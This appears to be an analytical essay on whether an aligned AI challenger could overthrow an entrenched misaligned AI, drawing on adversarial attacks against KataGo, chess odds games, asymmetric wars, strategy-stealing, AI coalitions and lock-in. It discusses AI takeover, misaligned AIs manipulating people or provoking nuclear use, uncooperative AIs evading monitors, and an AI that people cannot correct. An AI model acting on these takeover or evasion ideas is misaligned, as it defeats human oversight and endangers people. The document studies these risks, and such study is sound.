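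Repeating the training against the repaired version produced a different attack. The new attacker sets up a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. The table shows the attacker's results against KataGo without the passing rule.

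| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but ten million visits per move take about 2,400 times as much computation as 4,096, and over an hour on a powerful home computer. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games it had lost.

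The attacker itself plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. As in rock-paper-scissors, no single scale of strength can describe these players, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and human amateurs beat the attacker.

A Go expert on the team, Kellin Pelrine, then studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the ring attack without a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program unconnected to the team, and even won after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional given that handicap would beat practically anyone.

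The attacking program did much worse against opponents it had not trained against. It won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, and other people have used the ring attack against several more programs. People who understood the attack could apparently adapt it to a new opponent, whereas the program had mostly learned how KataGo plays.

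### Three attempts at a repair

Starting in December 2022, 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games began from ring positions. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it started winning again, taking 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo that had much more of this training. They also tried two other defenses. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type had caused the blind spot. The defenses worked well against old attacks, but new attackers beat all three.

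| Defended program | New attacker | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Attack with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
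| Defender after nine rounds | Attacker that had not seen the earlier rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 65 percent and the 56 percent come from different attackers playing different versions of KataGo, so the small gap between them isn't evidence that deeper search made little difference. The 27 percent, from the project's website *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows the effect of 16 times as much search against a single attacker.

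In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the rules then forbid it to recapture. Most of the other reliable attacks were variations on the ring. A person who has learned to watch for one kind of ring can easily deal with the others, but the retrained programs did not generalize this way.

The defenses did make attacks require more computing power. Over the nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much as the defenders. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. They suggest training against many more attacks, or letting the defender keep learning while someone tries to exploit it.

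### Research since then

These results are for programs from 2022 to 2024, so they don't show whether today's KataGo has the same weakness. Ju, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined both types of network and reported that the chance of a successful ring attack fell from 70 to 24 percent. But they tested this on 24 recorded games from Wang and colleagues. The earlier defenses failed when fresh attackers were trained against them, and nobody ran that test on the new network.

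The fighting game Street Fighter has the same problem as Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers froze each trained fighter and then trained an opponent to exploit it. Each opponent learned to win more than half its games, even when the fighter had also trained against opponents.

Language models also have weaknesses of this kind, but training can reduce them. In *GPT-Red* (2026), a varied group of defending models trained at the same time as an attacking model. The defenders improved faster and became more robust than defenders that trained against attackers that could not learn. An incumbent could do the same on a huge scale by having copies of itself search for its weaknesses before a challenger did. It might still have some weaknesses, even if it became more robust than other models.

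*AutoDojo* (2026) tested defenses for AI agents that may encounter hostile instructions in text they read. If the defender retrains its detector on known attacks, the attacker can search again for one that gets through. The most robust systems restricted where an agent could get the details of its actions, rather than trying to recognize hostile text, so a successful deception could do less harm. This resembles the isolation that protected DARPA's helicopter, and an incumbent could use the same approach to limit the damage from blind spots it had not found.

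### Would a challenger have the attacker's advantages?

The attack on KataGo benefited from an opponent that did not change, unlimited practice games, a small set of legal moves and no penalty for failure. An incumbent AI that learned from its losses, hid its weights (the numbers that determine how its network behaves) and retaliated would remove most of these advantages.

KataGo could not change during the attacker's training, but an incumbent could correct all its copies after the first attack it noticed, as developers patch a software flaw. The Go defenses suggest that this would take little effort. A challenger should therefore expect to use each exploit only once, or many times within a few hours. That might be enough if the exploit disabled something the incumbent could not quickly replace, but it would be of little use in a long war.

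Practice would be the hardest condition to reproduce. The challenger could not test attacks on the real incumbent a million times without giving itself away. It might practice on an old copy or a related model, but the Go attacks transferred unreliably even between versions of the same program. The passing attack won nearly every game against the newest KataGo but only about 22 percent of games against a version from a quarter of the way through its training. Pelrine won without practice games only because he could study records of successful attacks, which a challenger would not have.

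Limited computing power is another obstacle. The ring attack on KataGo took 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo did. If the challenger had a thousandth of the computing power that went into training the incumbent, a comparable attack would take 140 times what the challenger had. Even an attack like the passing attack, which took much less, would need slightly more than was available.

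Go's small set of legal moves made the attacker's search manageable, but Tseng and colleagues chose the game partly because that small set should also make a program easier to defend. Outside a board game, an incumbent would have many more possible weaknesses, but a challenger would have far more to search through to find them.

The ability to retry without penalty may have mattered most. In a blog post, ArnieChipmunk, a chess candidate master, describes beating an engine that started without a rook, after almost 100 failed attempts. If each attempt had a 2 percent chance of success, a player with 100 attempts would have an 87 percent chance of winning at least once. But if the incumbent had a 50 percent chance of finding and destroying the challenger after each failure, the challenger's chance of ever succeeding would drop to about 4 percent.

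### How many pieces is skill worth?

The ring attack shows how a player with little general skill can win with equal material. In chess matches at odds, by contrast, the much better player starts with fewer pieces. That player is closer to the position of a challenger that has caught up or moved ahead in technology but has far fewer machines.

In a common form of odds, the engine starts without one knight. By the usual values, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, so a full set of pieces is worth 39 points and the engine starts with 36. The table combines results from Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) and VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. Leela is an engine that, like KataGo, learned by playing against itself.

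| Engine, without a knight | Human opponent | Speed | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo Dragon | Grandmasters, in three matches | Rapid | 7 out of 21 |
| Leela, ordinary version | David Navara | Rapid and blitz | 3 out of 10 |
| Leela, odds version | Aleksandr Lenderman | Rapid | 15 out of 18 |
| Leela, odds version | Awonder Liang | Rapid and blitz | 9.5 out of 14 |
| Leela, odds version | Joel Benjamin | Classical (slow) | 3.5 out of 8 |

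Benjamin was 60 and had a rating of 2,473, while Leela's was above 3,600. Under the standard rating formula, he would expect to score about one and a half points in 1,000 normal games, though this is only a rough guide because engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines. An 8 percent advantage in material was enough to turn near-certain defeat into a narrow victory. One reason is that equal exchanges make the advantage relatively larger. If each side loses 30 points of material, a lead of 39 to 36 becomes 9 to 6.

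Time also made a big difference. According to Leela Chess Zero's *leela vs gm joel benjamin* (2025), Liang drew four and lost six of his ten fastest games, which means he won one and drew three of the four slower ones. Benjamin had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, and Leela always moved at once. Two AIs would probably differ less in how well they used their time.

Leela's developers improved its results by training a network for odds games. An engine designed to play against perfect replies has no good plan when it is a knight down, because every plan should lose. The odds version sometimes makes objectively bad moves that people tend to answer wrongly. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time will win and lose equally often on average, even against an opponent who plays rock too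 often. Playing paper more often would beat that opponent, but an observant opponent could exploit the pattern. Benjamin won his first two games against Leela by blocking the position with symmetrical pawns, a type of position engines have long handled poorly.

A Go match in July 2026 provides a comparable measurement. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone advantage in each game. He had put his chances of winning at about 10 percent, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026), and some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Shin had spent months studying KataGo. A commentator credited the result to the decade human players had spent training with AI, and said that even three stones would have been difficult without it. Shin said he could not be confident of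 beating KataGo consistently at two stones.

The result suggests that people overestimated how large a material disadvantage KataGo's skill could overcome. It also shows how much a weaker player can learn from a stronger one that anyone can study at home, but an entrenched AI would not let its rivals study it this way.

These matches are a selective sample. Organizers choose handicaps that promise an interesting contest, so nobody has data on a chess engine that starts with a single pawn against a full set of pieces. The players are volunteers, many of the games are informal, and each match is short. Chess players also can't build new pieces, whereas an incumbent could add to its advantage throughout the war. The results show that skill can offset a modest material disadvantage, but we can't infer from them how much skill would help against an opponent with 1,000 times the resources.

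### Weak states in unequal wars

The best-known figures for larger differences in material come from *How the Weak Win Wars*, by the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001). It examined about 200 conflicts since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other, measured by population and armed forces combined. The weaker side won almost 30 percent of them, and more than half of those after 1950.

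Arreguín-Toft attributes much of this to strategy. He distinguishes direct approaches, which aim to destroy the enemy's armed forces, from indirect ones such as guerrilla warfare, which aim to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The stronger side won about three-quarters of the time when both used the same kind of approach, but the weaker side won more than 60 percent of the time when they used opposite kinds.

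A success rate of 30 percent is about what Tullock's formula gives a side outnumbered five to one if the decisiveness parameter m is 0.5. It is a poor guide to the chances of a weak state picked at random, so it is less encouraging for a challenger than it looks. Weak states that expect to lose often give in without fighting, so wars in which the weaker side had some reason for hope are overrepresented among those that take place. Each side also chooses its strategy to suit its circumstances. Some of the weaker sides that chose guerrilla warfare had mountains, jungles or a friendly neighbor, which might have helped them whatever strategy they used. Foreign allies also supplied many of them with weapons that are not counted in their own totals.

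Another problem is that the weaker side in many of these wars only needed the stronger state to leave. The stronger state was fighting far from home for something it could survive losing, and it withdrew when its voters or leaders lost patience. North Vietnam outlasted the United States but never came close to ruling it. A misaligned incumbent would have no voters, and it might treat any surviving rival as a threat to its existence. The war data therefore give some support to the idea that a challenger could make a territory not worth occupying, but much less to the idea that it could remove the incumbent from power.

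### The incumbent can look for exploits too

KataGo is clear evidence that an AI can be far stronger than its opponents on average and still have a fault that a weak player can exploit. A challenger could reasonably hope that the incumbent has such a fault. But the challenger might have one as well, and the incumbent would have more computing power to search for it.

AI developers already train strong players to exploit weak ones. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that practices against earlier versions of itself and against players deliberately given flaws typical of humans. The program tracks previous hands, so it can learn an opponent's habits during a session and adapt to them.

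A preserved earlier model would be especially vulnerable to such attacks. If the incumbent had its own copy, it could freeze the copy, play against it as often as it liked and lose without consequences. These conditions made the attack on KataGo possible, and the challenger would have almost none of them. The challenger's keepers could retrain it in secret, which might make attacks developed on the old copy less reliable. But Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that the incumbent could adapt those attacks after studying the new version, so the keepers would do best to reveal it as late as possible.

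## Would aligned systems, alone or together, fight at a disadvantage?

An aligned challenger as intelligent as the incumbent would still have different aims. It would have to protect people and would be limited in how it could do so, while a misaligned incumbent might have neither constraint. Other aligned systems could join the challenger, but an alliance has its own drawbacks.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

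In tic-tac-toe, the second player cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win. If one existed, the first player could open with any move and then follow that strategy, because an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. Game theorists call this a strategy-stealing argument. It requires only that both players have the same options, so neither has to observe or copy the other.

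In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) applied the idea to AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain it about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources such as money, land and computers, which their owner can later use for almost any purpose. Christiano was mainly interested in how the assumption might fail.

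In Christiano's example, an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that the humans could divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. The AI and the 99 groups would then differ only in what they wanted to do with the influence they gained. By symmetry, each should end up with the same influence on average, so humans would get 99 percent of the total.

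The argument is much less comforting when the misaligned side is larger. If a challenger has 10 percent of all resources, the incumbent's 90 percent is equivalent to nine players of the challenger's size. By symmetry, the challenger can then expect about 10 percent of long-run influence, either as a secure tenth of the world or a one-in-ten chance of ruling all of it.

Even 10 percent may be too much to expect, because the larger side can act together rather than as nine separate players. Suppose three people divide $300 by majority vote. By symmetry, each might expect $100, but two of them can vote together and take everything. The incumbent could also combine its forces against the challenger. Tullock's formula gives the challenger the same 10 percent if the decisiveness parameter m is 1, but much less if m is higher.

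*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* argues that if humanity held all the power, it could lose it only by making a mistake. An incumbent with nearly all the power would be in the same position. A challenger that played only as well as the incumbent could not expect to overtake it unless the incumbent made a mistake.

### What alignment costs

Christiano lists 11 ways the assumption could fail, some of which concern the difficulty of giving an AI the right goal. Training an AI toward a goal is easier when success is easy to check, and counting factories is much easier than judging whether people are living well. Lukas Finnveden adds in a reply that institutions, too, are easier to build around a goal that is easy to check. An incumbent with a simple goal could therefore build reliable successors more easily than an aligned challenger could. But a misaligned AI's goals might be as complicated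 as human ones, and then both sides would have this problem.

Such a loss matters more if it recurs than if it happens once. If people used a fifth of the challenger's resources for their present needs and the challenger then grew as fast as the incumbent, its share would fall from 10 percent to about 8 percent and stay there. If alignment instead slowed the challenger's growth so that it lost 2 percent relative to the incumbent every year, its share would be below 4 percent after 50 years and would keep falling.

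Human supervision could put an aligned challenger at a continual disadvantage. If the incumbent thought 120 times as fast as a person, it would gain the equivalent of five days to think whenever the challenger waited an hour for human approval. People who had just lost control of the world to one AI would have good reason to restrict another. Byrnes lists people's limited trust in good AIs as one reason such AIs might fail to stop bad ones.

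The usual reply is that people can delegate authority in advance. Christiano does not expect people to understand every move their AI makes. They could ask it to acquire flexible influence and keep that influence under their control, then decide later how to use it. A government at war does something similar when it gives its generals an objective and a few limits instead of approving every attack.

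Wei Dai, who debated the proposal with Christiano, doubted that an AI could both defer to its users and keep up with rivals. Users make mistakes, and an AI that went along with those mistakes would do worse than one that pursued the users' real goals as well as it could. A misaligned rival could also exploit the mistakes. Christiano answered that the AI should follow what its users would want after reflection. That would avoid many mistakes, but the AI would have to judge correctly what its users would conclude, and they might have no way to check its judgment.

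Byrnes considers a more drastic solution, a friendly AI that does not let people correct it. This would remove the delay and much of the vulnerability to human error. But if its builders were wrong about its aims, they could not stop it. So the benefit of delegating to the AI depends on how well they have tested it, and a hidden project would have had little opportunity for testing.

### Protecting people

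Misaligned AIs can also use tactics that aligned AIs would have to avoid. Byrnes lists stealing resources, manipulating people, and causing wars, pandemics and blackouts, in a passage quoted by Max Ra, a reader of his AI safety series. Seth Herd, commenting on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, considers existing nuclear weapons the biggest risk. A misaligned AI would not have to build its own if it could trick or provoke a government into using them.

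Much of this asymmetry comes from biology. A pandemic kills people but not computers, and the challenger could not release a disease that killed only the incumbent. A blackout would damage both sides, but the challenger would also have to consider the hospitals and water pumps on the same power grid. If people lived among the incumbent's factories, bombing the factories would kill some of the people the challenger wanted to free. This handicap would be smaller if the incumbent had moved its industry to deserts or into space, and it would disappear if the incumbent had already killed everyone the challenger wanted to protect.

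But people do not have to do the fighting. Carlsmith, a philosopher who discussed these questions in a 2025 talk, compares an aligned AI to a guard hired to protect someone's children. The children's weakness does not make the guard weaker, though the guard cannot leave them to chase an intruder.

Better protection would give the guard more freedom. Replying to a scenario in which a misaligned AI wipes out humanity, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues in *My response to AI 2027* that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings by then. More advanced technology could add microscopic air filters inside the body and an automatic system that prepares people's immune systems for each new pathogen.

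Buterin's argument assumes that the second-strongest AI is nearly as strong as the first and has access to the buildings. A late challenger might have neither advantage. It could instead move people into sealed refuges, but these are hard to hide. If growing food and supplying air took 10 kilowatts per person, a refuge for 1,000 people would use 10 megawatts, about the size at which data centers start to be recognizable in satellite images. A challenger that openly held well-defended territory could build many such refuges, but a secret one might have to leave people where they were and risk the incumbent retaliating against them.

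Refuges would not protect the people in charge from manipulation if news and messages still reached them. Isolating them would solve that problem, but they would then have to make decisions without knowing what was happening outside. Finnveden lists people's wish to stay in touch with the world without going insane as one reason the strategy-stealing assumption could fail.

### Can good values compete?

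Carlsmith asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if aligning an AI took no extra effort or resources. He separates this from problems such as arms races, in which all sides lose and would prefer an agreement. A rival whose aims themselves help it win is a harder case, because it has no reason to agree to give up that advantage.

His main example is a "locust-like" AI, which values growth and consumption for their own sake. It might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1 percent faster. That would save about 10,000 years on a million-year journey, enough to claim the next galaxy first if both sides set out together. An aligned civilization could match that speed only by burning the resources it wanted to use. But an AI that wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips would have the same problem, so only misaligned AIs with particular aims have this advantage.

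It also depends on whether such an AI could take territory from others. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated about an 80 percent chance that defense has the advantage in space. By that estimate, leaving locust-like rivals alone would reduce the future's value by about 20 percent on average. The commenter gave no calculation for the 80 percent, and Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare.

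Other differences would matter much earlier in a war on Earth. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned AI may be willing to lie and exploit others, or to act without considering whether it is making a mistake. It might also not care whether its successors share its values, in which case it would not need to check them. Wei Dai suggests that the best way to gain resources might involve running huge numbers of programs that suffer. An aligned AI could discover the same method but would refuse to use it.

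Not every difference favors the misaligned side. An AI willing to risk destroying the world could have an advantage, but Christiano doubts it would be large, since extinction is much easier to cause on purpose than by accident. Finnveden notes that small groups benefit from large groups' spending on shared safety. If both sides wanted to keep the planet usable, the misaligned incumbent would have more to lose from a disaster and might pay for most of the precautions.

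Carlsmith's solution to the locust problem is to prevent such AIs from arising, or at least from growing powerful. He finds this frightening, because it might require central control that could become tyrannical or stop all progress. Prevention also comes too late if the locust-like AI is already the incumbent. A challenger would first have to defeat it, or at least keep it away from territory it had not yet consumed.

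### Would more AIs mean more aligned ones?

If each new AI had only a small chance of being aligned, people might do better to build several. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider this in a draft on the "polarity problem", the question of how likely a single AI is to end up dominant rather than several sharing power. In their example, each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, the winner has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If a large population survives, about a tenth of it will be aligned and can speak up for humanity.

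Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many AIs to one, partly because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. Suppose two rival AIs hold 48 and 47 percent of all resources and an aligned AI holds the remaining 5 percent. Both rivals would want the aligned AI's support. Much of this benefit would disappear after a takeover, because a single incumbent with, say, 90 percent of resources would not need that support. They also warn that humans could become civilian casualties if the AIs kept fighting one another.

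The chance of getting at least one aligned AI depends on how closely the AIs' successes and failures are linked. If ten AIs each have an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65 percent. But AIs built with similar methods may share faults. The table compares four cases, in all of which each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned.

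| How the ten AIs are related | At least one aligned | At least three aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 7% |
| Half the time independent, otherwise all alike | 38% | 9% |
| A shared method has a 20% chance of being sound, and then aligns each AI half the time | 20% | 19% |
| Always all alike | 10% | 10% |

If alignment is correlated across AIs, it is less likely that at least one is aligned, but when one is, others probably are too. If one aligned AI could win, people would want ten very different designs, but if winning took three, the shared method in the table would give them a better chance than ten independent attempts. In either case, they would also have to deal with the misaligned AIs they had built.

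### What a coalition gains and loses

Several aligned AIs could pool their resources, which by Lanchester's square law would make them much stronger than if the incumbent could fight them one at a time. If their designs differed, an exploit that worked against one might fail against the others, and the coalition could survive losing any one member.

However, a coalition may act more slowly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model compares three periods of time. The attack time is how long the first AI needs to prepare and carry out an attack on its rivals, the defense time is how long a later AI needs to protect itself, and the lag is how much later that AI started. The first AI ends up alone if

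attack time < lag + defense time.

If the attack takes 100 days, a challenger that starts 60 days late and needs 30 days to prepare its defense is ready with ten days to spare. If it spends another 15 days negotiating with allies, it is five days too late. The alliance would make up for the time spent negotiating if pooled work cut the defense time from 30 days to 15.

A long enough lag matters more than any plausible saving of this kind. In one of the draft's examples, the average lag is 60 units of time, the attack takes 6 and the defense 3, and a single AI is almost certain to dominate. With a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, the chance of a single AI dominating falls to about 0.3 percent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. The model assumes that a successful attack permanently disempowers the loser, so it is better at describing how an incumbent could become entrenched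 than how a later challenger might remove it.

A larger coalition, like a larger team, is also harder to hide. If capturing one group exposed the others, each new group would put the whole coalition at greater risk. If the groups knew nothing about each other, the chance that some survived would be much higher, but they could not plan a joint attack.

Trust may be the hardest problem for a coalition. Suppose 100 AIs apply to join, 10 of them aligned, and a test accepts 90 percent of the aligned ones and 10 percent of the misaligned ones. It would admit nine of each, so half the members would be misaligned. Some of the misaligned members might still help fight the incumbent, but they could also betray the coalition to it or turn on the coalition after a victory.

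A challenger could build a coalition much more safely if it found a reliable way to inspect other AIs' goals, though its human allies would first have to trust its account of how the method worked. In the discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, the forecaster Eli Lifland considers whether AIs might find such a method before humans do. He thinks misaligned AIs would then have to hide it from people, which could be difficult unless they were far more intelligent than humans.

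### Staying aligned while growing

A challenger that won territory would need to build more AIs, and some could turn out misaligned. In 2026, the research group EleutherAI published a model of how this could undermine an aligned majority. It divides the AI labor that builds new AI into a cooperative pool, which supports human oversight, and an uncooperative pool, which undermines oversight. The cooperative pool starts with 95 percent of the labor.

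In the model's central case, the cooperative and uncooperative pools are equally good at producing successors like themselves, which EleutherAI justifies partly by the strategy-stealing assumption. But about 6 percent of the cooperative pool's successors turn out uncooperative by accident, and EleutherAI assumes that the uncooperative pool never produces cooperative successors by accident. If each generation replaced the last and nobody repaired the faults, the cooperative share would fall from 95 percent to about 50 percent in ten generations, even though neither pool was better at competing.

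Cooperative AIs and humans in the model slow this process by detecting and fixing misbehavior, while uncooperative AIs develop ways to evade them. In the central case, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 percent. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high risk, and only 35 percent of its simulations with varied assumptions stayed below that level. Either halving the accidental leakage or roughly tripling the monitoring would bring the central case under 10 percent.

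The monitors might not notice if they were losing. For every simulation that ended well, there was one that ended badly with almost the same record of observed misbehavior. A sudden rise in misalignment, however, usually showed up in the record, because the uncooperative AIs needed time to develop new ways to evade detection.

EleutherAI acknowledges that the evidence for several of the most important values in its model is weak. The model also assumes that all misbehavior can spread to later systems, which is not true today. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5 percent. The model does not cover open conflict or an uncooperative pool that is already dominant, so the 35 percent figure cannot be used to estimate a challenger's chance of defeating an incumbent.

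The one-way leakage is still a reason for a challenger to grow carefully. If it copied only systems it had already tested, it would produce fewer misaligned successors but improve more slowly. An incumbent would not face the same leakage, since a misaligned AI is unlikely to produce an aligned one by accident, but it could produce successors with other misaligned goals. EleutherAI notes that uncooperative AIs might not form a coherent team, and an incumbent made up of many such systems would have to keep them from turning on one another.

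## Could the incumbent's hold fail from within?

A challenger too weak to defeat the incumbent might hide and wait for it to weaken. No human regime has been permanent, and many fell without losing a war. An AI would lack some of the weaknesses that brought those regimes down, but it might have others that human rulers never had.

### What ended past regimes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, discuss four causes: foreign intervention, the death of rulers, social and technological change, and rebellion.

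Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Other countries can also undermine a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, since a new leader may have different views. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that if dictators did not age, they would stay in power only four years longer on average, evidently because most of them lose power in other ways.

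New technology can change what people value. Farming brought people into larger groups, which favored hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Rebellions succeed either because the regime's own soldiers and officials turn against it or because the rebels are strong enough to win anyway.

A regime run entirely by AIs could avoid most of this. AIs do not age. Machines that shared the regime's aims would replace the soldiers and officials who might betray it, and other rebels would be far too weak to overthrow it. New inventions would stop disturbing the regime at technological maturity, or earlier if it was so strong that no invention could help a weaker group overtake it. Foreign intervention would remain a threat unless a single institution governed the world, and a challenger with its own territory would pose that threat.

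### Exact copies and majority votes

A constitution preserves only its drafters' words, so later generations have to guess what the drafters would have thought about new problems. A regime run by AIs could store a whole mind instead. When a difficult case came up, the regime could start a fresh copy, explain the case and ask for a judgment. The copy would have had no experiences since the founding that could have changed its values.

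Hardware faults could still damage a stored mind or disrupt its reasoning, but the regime could compare several copies and follow the majority. If each copy independently makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, the majority of three copies is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. That is a 2.7 percent chance that exactly two are wrong (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) plus a 0.1 percent chance that all three are. Every two additional copies cut the error rate by roughly two-thirds.

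Now suppose the copies also share a fault that makes them all wrong in the same 1 percent of cases. In the other 99 percent, their errors are independent as before.

| Copies voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 1.0% |

With the shared fault, adding copies cannot bring the error rate below 1 percent. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction depends on independent errors. They think assuming independence is reasonable for small hardware faults but not for larger disturbances, such as a meteor that hits the whole computer. Storing copies in distant places would protect the regime against the meteor, but not against a flaw that every copy shares. A thousand copies of the Go program KataGo would probably all lose to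 the same ring attack, so a vote among them would not help.

Random hardware faults are therefore very unlikely to bring down an incumbent. A shared flaw would give a challenger a better chance, because error correction would preserve the flaw along with everything else.

### Can an AI learn without changing its aims?

An AI's aims can also change while its hardware works properly. An AI that runs an economy has to keep learning, and what it learns may change its aims. Human values seem to consist of many intuitions and habits of thought, which experience can alter, and an AI's values may be similar. The concepts behind an aim can change too. For example, an AI that aims to protect people might have to decide whether a digital copy of a brain is a person.

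Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the regime could regularly reset its AIs to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and present an important decision to several restored copies in different ways to see whether they agree. Suppose each AI has a 1 percent chance per month of drifting away from the regime's aims. Out of a million AIs, about 114,000 would drift over a year without resets. With daily resets, only about 335 would have drifted by the end of any one day.

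Resets also erase what the AIs have learned. An AI that spends months designing a new chip can't start over every morning, so the regime would have to let some AIs accumulate experience and have fresher copies check their work. A regime that was very afraid of drift could go further and halt philosophy, technological progress or both.

A regime that kept using an older, more predictable AI would be vulnerable to anyone outside its reach who built a better one, so it would have to stop everyone else from doing so. A singleton might manage this, but a dominant system with independent rivals could not both remain unchanged and keep its lead.

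### The condition behind million-year stability

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an AI-run institution could pursue fixed aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This holds only if the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of AIs that reliably share its aims, tries to stay in power, and doesn't meet an alien civilization of similar strength.

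They are especially confident that a hold on power could last millions of years on Earth, because a civilization willing to stagnate could avoid most sources of change. They are less certain that it could rule out every kind of drift. Among outside threats, they are most uncertain about cyberattacks, since a hack might do worldwide damage if power were highly centralized.

They do not discuss whether such stability would be possible after a misaligned AI took over. A singleton would at least have the necessary dominance, but a dominant system would not, because some rivals would still be independent. Either kind of incumbent would also need to know how to build AIs that shared its aims.

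### An incumbent that nobody designed to last

The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* has designers who can spend years testing its AIs, but a misaligned incumbent would have got its aims by accident. Salib (2024) gives an example in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Researchers rewarded a program for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key helped the program earn more reward. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the program had learned to value keys for their own sake and still collected all of them before opening the last chest.

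An incumbent with aims like this might act on them unpredictably in situations unlike its training. It might also lack stable aims. Some commenters on *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (KvmanThinking, 2025) doubted that an AI able to improve itself would necessarily care about keeping its values, since language models seem to have different values in different contexts.

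Copies of the incumbent could also be rivals from the start. Salib points out that training usually rewards an AI only for what it does itself. An AI might therefore learn to want to make as many paperclips as possible itself, rather than wanting as many as possible to exist. Perfect copying would make this problem worse, because an exact copy would also want to make all the paperclips itself and would compete with the original for the same metal.

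Rivalry within the incumbent would not necessarily lead to war. According to Salib, AIs might be able to cooperate more easily than people because they could show each other their code or predict what an exact copy would do. They would also share an interest in keeping outsiders from power. A divided incumbent might therefore waste resources and react slowly without breaking apart. That would help a challenger hide or hold territory more than it would help the challenger win.

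Branches of the incumbent with different experience might disagree even if they all began with the same unselfish aim. The incumbent could prevent this by having one central group of copies interpret its aims for every branch, but an error or a successful attack at the center could then mislead them all.

### The incumbent's own alignment problem

The incumbent may also be unable to improve itself safely. *The AI AI safety problem* (2020) argues that an AI undergoing rapid self-improvement has to solve the safety problem again at every step, which might slow it down. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* argues that if people cannot ensure that a more capable AI shares their aims, an AI of roughly human intelligence probably cannot either, so it should hesitate to create one.

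Salib develops the argument in the most detail. Suppose an AI's developers reward it for making paperclips, and it learns to value bending metal into shape. It trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and learns to value casting instead. The successor is now a powerful rival to the original AI, because it wants the same metal for a different purpose. The original could not just copy its own goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

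Salib knew of only one earlier academic paper on the question, by the economist Joshua Gans. Gans assumed that an AI could improve itself only by building narrower systems to gain power, and that it could not solve the alignment problem. Salib dropped both assumptions and asked in what order an AI would acquire three abilities.

| Ability | Who has it among humans |
|---|---|
| Recognizing that a more capable AI might be dangerous | Most people |
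| Improving AI beyond the state of the art | A small number of experts |
| Aligning a more capable AI | Nobody |

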